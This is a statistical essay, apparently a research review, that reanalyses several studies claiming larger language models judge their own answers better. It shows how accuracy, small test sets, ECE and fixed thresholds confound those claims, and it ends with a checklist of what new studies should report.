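| 99% | 990 | 10 | 0.052 |

The rarer kind of answer, correct or incorrect, limits the precision of the AUROC, so measuring an accurate model equally precisely takes many more questions than measuring a mediocre one. The 5% and 95% rows differ because of the shape the formula assumes for the confidence distributions. Anyone with the individual answers can avoid that assumption by resampling the questions many times and recomputing the AUROC each time.

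If a small model has 50% accuracy and a large one 95%, the difference between their AUROCs has a standard error of √(0.014² + 0.025²), or about 0.029. The 95% margin is then about ±0.056, so an apparent gain of 0.04 could be due to chance. This calculation treats the two measurements as independent. When both models answer the same questions, resampling those questions for both models at once gives a better estimate of the margin, which is often narrower.

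The sample size for a trend across model sizes is the number of models, not the number of questions. Adding questions makes each point on the scaling curve more precise, but it doesn't add points. With four independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a straight-line slope extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, compared with about 2 in a large sample. If the models come from only two families, any conclusion about other families is even weaker.

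### A growing gap in accuracy

Kadavath and colleagues had models judge their own answers with P(True), then compared the accuracy of all the answers with the accuracy of those with P(True) above 50%. The gap grew with model size. The researchers took this to suggest that models get better at judging answers, relative to producing them, as they grow.

The gap depends on accuracy even if the judge never changes. Suppose a judge accepts a share *h* of correct answers (the hit rate) and a share *f* of wrong ones (the false-alarm rate). With base accuracy *a*, the accuracy among accepted answers is *ah*/(*ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*). Subtracting *a* gives:

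gap = *a*(1 − *a*)(*h* − *f*) / (*ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

For a judge with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, the results are:

| Base accuracy | Share of answers accepted | Accuracy among accepted answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 23% | 13 points |
| 40% | 50% | 64% | 24 points |
| 80% | 70% | 91% | 11 points |

If a model family's accuracy rose from 10% to 40%, the gap would nearly double even if the judge stayed the same. If accuracy then rose to 80%, the gap would halve. The gap is largest when accuracy equals √*f*/(√*f* + √*h*), which is 38% for this judge. The gap must also be small on the tasks where the smaller models got almost everything wrong, because there are hardly any correct answers for the judge to accept.

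The fixed 50% threshold causes a second problem, since a model can rank its answers well and still place nearly all of them on the same side of the threshold. When the 52-billion-parameter model judged arithmetic answers using only a fixed prompt, almost all of them had a P(True) above 50%, although correct answers clearly tended to score higher than wrong ones. If the judge in the table became more confident about every answer without ranking them any better, and accepted 98% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones, the gap at 40% accuracy would shrink from 24 points to about 7. Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt mainly improved calibration, so some of the gaps in the study depend on where the confidences fall relative to 50% as well as on how well they rank answers.

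The study does well on most of the other checks. It plots base accuracy beside the accuracy of accepted answers, which makes this reanalysis possible, and its four models come from one family and trained on the same number of tokens. Unit tests graded the code, so answering style mattered less than in a comparison of text. But HumanEval has only 164 problems. With one answer per problem, if a small model solved eight of them and had an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error of that AUROC would be about 0.10. Because HumanEval is so small, the researchers added a larger set of Python functions for their work on P(IK) and reserved 2,000 of them for testing.

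The finding that larger models judge answers better holds up, because larger judges also have higher AUROC when judges of all sizes see the same answers. The growing gap doesn't show that judging improves faster than answering. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the sizes of the two gains can't be compared because they have no common unit.

### A scaling curve from two developers

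*SELFDOUBT* measures uncertainty from the text a model writes while reasoning. It counts hedging words such as "perhaps" and divides that count by one plus the number of checking words such as "verify". It combines this ratio with the model's stated confidence. The paper plots AUROC against size for two Qwen3 models and two GPT OSS models (open models from OpenAI), and reports a steady rise from 0.77 to 0.84.

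AUROC is a reasonable metric for this question, but the paper reports accuracy only as a pooled figure of about 80% for all seven models, so readers can't tell how much of the rise in AUROC accompanies higher accuracy. The smallest and largest models also come from different developers, so their training recipes differ.

The definition of size also matters. Both GPT OSS models are mixtures of experts, and the 120-billion-parameter one uses only about 5 billion parameters per token. If the plot used active parameters, this model would sit close to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which is now at the opposite end of the curve.

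The paper lists separate results for the parts of its score and for other methods. Averaging these over the three question sets gives the following AUROCs:

| Model | Combined score | Hedging ratio alone | Stated confidence alone | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.775 | 0.782 | 0.646 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.788 | 0.756 | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.791 | 0.746 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
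| GPT OSS 120B | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.838 | 0.765 |

The hedging ratio, which is the new part of the method, hardly differs between the smallest and largest models. Stated confidence improves by 0.19, which accounts for the rise in the combined score. All the columns are based on essentially the same answers, so they share the same accuracy and grading errors. To explain this difference, a change in accuracy would have to affect stated confidence much more than the hedging ratio, which is possible but not the simplest explanation. Comparing several confidence methods on one set of answers is an easy control, and many papers already contain the data for it.

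The combined score is 0.013 higher for the larger Qwen3 model than for the smaller one, and 0.050 higher for the larger GPT OSS model than for the smaller one. But AUROC falls from 0.808 to 0.736 in Qwen3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 0.864 to 0.847 in GPT OSS on MMLU-Pro. Stated confidence alone improves with size in both families on all three question sets.

Each set has at most 300 questions. At 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.027 for 300 questions and 0.034 for GPQA's 198. The difference between two models' average AUROCs then has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.05. The rise from the smallest to the largest model exceeds this margin, the rise within GPT OSS is about equal to it, and the rise within Qwen3 is well below it.

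A straight line fitted to the four models has a slope of 0.046 per tenfold increase in size, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.008 to 0.084. That interval assumes the four models are independent. If each family counts as one observation instead, the slopes are 0.024 and 0.064, and the interval for their average is −0.21 to +0.30, so these two families can't support a general claim about scaling.

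The number of usable answers also differs. On MMLU-Pro, the analysis includes only 225 of 300 answers from the smallest Qwen3, but 296 from the larger one. If the smallest model's unusable answers were mostly to hard questions, its AUROC was calculated on an easier set of questions than the larger model's.

The paper deserves credit for listing these counts and for reviewing all 54 answers that contained no hedging words and that the benchmark marked wrong. The answer key or the grading was at fault in 30 cases, the question was ambiguous in 16, and the answer was a real error in only 8. Seven of the 54 answers came from GPT OSS 120B, and none of them was a real error.

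Correcting those grades would probably raise the largest model's AUROC, because its score ranks these answers among the most reliable. But one person did the review, and only for this group of answers, so we can't use it to correct the whole curve.

The descriptive result for stated confidence still holds. In both families, the larger model's stated confidence ranked its answers better on every set. The data don't show whether parameter count, accuracy or training caused this.

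### Calibration results without accuracy

*The Origins of Stochasticity* concludes that larger models give lower uncertainty estimates. Lower uncertainty alone doesn't show better self-knowledge, but the paper also reports calibration and ranking. It compares two sizes of Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters) and two of Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion), and tests DeepSeek-V3. For direct answers, its tables report seven metrics for each of 16 confidence methods, but they have no column for accuracy.

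The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.2 on TriviaQA:

| Confidence method | AUROC, 1B → 3B | ECE, 1B → 3B | Brier score, 1B → 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer probability (MaxSeqProb) | 0.618 → 0.597 | 0.290 → 0.518 | 0.290 → 0.518 |
| Token probability (MaxTokProb) | 0.580 → 0.532 | 0.692 → 0.469 | 0.685 → 0.467 |
| Average token entropy | 0.581 → 0.590 | 0.247 → 0.055 | 0.273 → 0.248 |
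| Semantic entropy | 0.769 → 0.814 | 0.453 → 0.306 | 0.380 → 0.281 |
| P(True) | 0.523 → 0.487 | 0.386 → 0.210 | 0.364 → 0.306 |

The first two rows are enough to estimate the missing accuracies. ECE and the Brier score are both close to the accuracy when a confidence score is near 0 on nearly every answer, and close to the error rate when it is near 1. The whole-answer probability is usually near 0 because it is the product of many token probabilities, while the token probability is usually near 1. The first row implies accuracies of about 29% and 52% for the two models, and the second implies about 31% and 53%. This close agreement makes the estimates credible.

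Accuracy therefore rose by about 22 points between the two sizes. The ECE of the score near 0 worsened by 23 points, and the ECE of the score near 1 improved by 22. We would expect almost exactly these changes if the scores had stayed the same and only accuracy had changed. The researchers could have reported that calibration improves or worsens with size, depending on which score they chose.

Average token entropy shows the same problem in a less extreme form. Its ECE falls from 0.247 to 0.055, but its AUROC hardly changes. These numbers are consistent with average confidence staying a little above 50% while accuracy rises to meet it.

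As model size increased in Llama 3.2, ECE fell for 15 of the 16 methods and rose for one, while AUROC rose for ten and fell for six. In Qwen3, AUROC rose for 15 of the 16, including P(True), which went from 0.650 to 0.858 even though its ECE worsened from 0.507 to 0.535. In Llama 3.2, P(True)'s AUROC fell and its ECE improved. A general claim that uncertainty estimates improve with size would hide these differences between families and metrics.

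The precision of the results varies greatly by task. On TriviaQA, the paper's margins for AUROC are mostly between 0.005 and 0.008. On HumanEval, the AUROC of P(True) fell from 0.703 in the smaller Qwen3 model to 0.636 in the larger, but the margins are 0.043 and 0.048, so the decline could easily be chance. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a margin of about 0.044 for the larger model, close to the published one. This calculation uses an accuracy of 67%, inferred from a constant score in the same table that has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, a Brier score of 0.25 and an ECE of 0.17.

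Each family also contributes only one pair of models, and the larger model in a pair has at most three times as many parameters as the smaller one.

The paper publishes many metrics side by side, so readers can separate ranking from calibration and even reconstruct accuracy. It also compares models within families, which avoids the main weakness of the *SELFDOUBT* curve. The larger models do have lower ECE for most methods on TriviaQA, but this isn't evidence of better self-knowledge. The improvement in ranking by methods that compare repeated answers is better evidence. For semantic entropy, AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.814 in Llama 3.2 and from 0.699 to 0.753 in Qwen3. Accuracy could still explain part of both gains.

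### A balanced comparison of twelve models

In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested two generations each of InternVL and Qwen-VL, which are models that answer questions about images. They tested three sizes from each generation, with about 2 billion, 7 or 8 billion, and 26 to 72 billion parameters. Because every generation includes all three sizes, differences between families can't easily produce a false trend with size.

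They conclude that size has little effect on AUROC, while coverage mostly follows accuracy. They also point out one exception, P(True). The table shows the average AUROC at each size for the best method of each type. Kernel language entropy samples ten answers and measures how far they agree in meaning. The last column gives the average change from the smallest to the largest model, with each generation counted once:

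| Method | 2B | 7–8B | 26–72B | Average change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 | +0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | +0.01 (−0.07 to 0.08) |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | +0.01 (−0.06 to 0.07) |

P(True) improved in all four generations, by 0.03 to 0.13. The other two methods show no clear trend, but their intervals allow a moderate gain or loss, so "no detectable effect" would describe them better than "no effect". The intervals may also be too narrow, because two generations from one developer are not fully independent.

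All three methods scored the same answers, so the control from the *SELFDOUBT* data applies here too. If the larger models' remaining errors were just easier to detect, the other methods should probably have improved as well. The rise for P(True) is therefore some evidence that larger models are better at judging answers they have already given, though they may do this by solving the problem again.

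Seifi and colleagues also argue that the choice of method affects AUROC more than the choice of model. This comparison depends on which methods the study includes. Without the four weakest methods, the spread in average AUROC across methods shrinks from 0.15 to 0.09, close to the spread of 0.08 across models.

Their result on coverage is easier to defend because they calculate how much coverage accuracy allows. A perfect ranking would accept all the correct answers, a share *a* of the total, and then add wrong ones until these made up the permitted share *r* of accepted answers. The total coverage *c* then satisfies *c* = *a* + *rc*, which gives:

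highest possible coverage = *a* / (1 − *r*), up to 100%

With a permitted error rate of 20%, a model with 48% accuracy can cover at most 60% of the questions, while one with 70% accuracy could cover 88%. At 8 billion parameters, moving from InternVL2 to InternVL3.5 raised accuracy from 57.3% to 67.4%. The AUROC of kernel language entropy barely changed (0.77 and 0.76), but its coverage rose from 37% to 60%. Anyone who plotted only coverage could have mistaken this rise for an improvement in ranking.

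The weakest parts of the evidence are the grading and the small size of some test sets. A language model graded each answer as right or wrong, and a long answer with one false claim could count as entirely wrong. The averages also give a set of 60 questions the same weight as one of 2,017. With 60 questions, 56% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.06. The paper reports standard deviations of at most 0.01, but these describe variation between repeated runs on the same questions, so they leave out the larger error from sampling so few questions.

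The finding about coverage still holds after the checks, as does the improvement in P(True) within these families. Because the comparison doesn't keep training data constant, we can't attribute that improvement to parameter count alone.

### What a new study should report

A paper that gives the following information allows readers to make all six checks:

- for each model, the total and active parameter counts, family, training tokens, any distillation, and whether it is a base or fine-tuned version, with unknown items marked as unknown
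- for each model and question set, the number of correct, wrong and unusable answers, and the rule for handling unusable ones
- AUROC and average confidence beside accuracy, with ECE and its binning rule if the claim concerns calibration, and coverage or selective risk if it concerns deployment
- at least two confidence methods applied to the same answers
- a sample of grades checked by people for every model, with separate rates for correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked correct
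- the trend within each family, an interval that reflects the number of questions, and another that reflects the number of models or families
- for a claim about self-knowledge beyond accuracy, a comparison at equal accuracy, with the matching method and the accuracy at which it holds
- a file with one row per answer, containing the question's identifier, the response, its length, the grade and every confidence score

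The file matters most, because a reader can use it to recalculate the metrics, correct the grades and try another way of matching accuracy.
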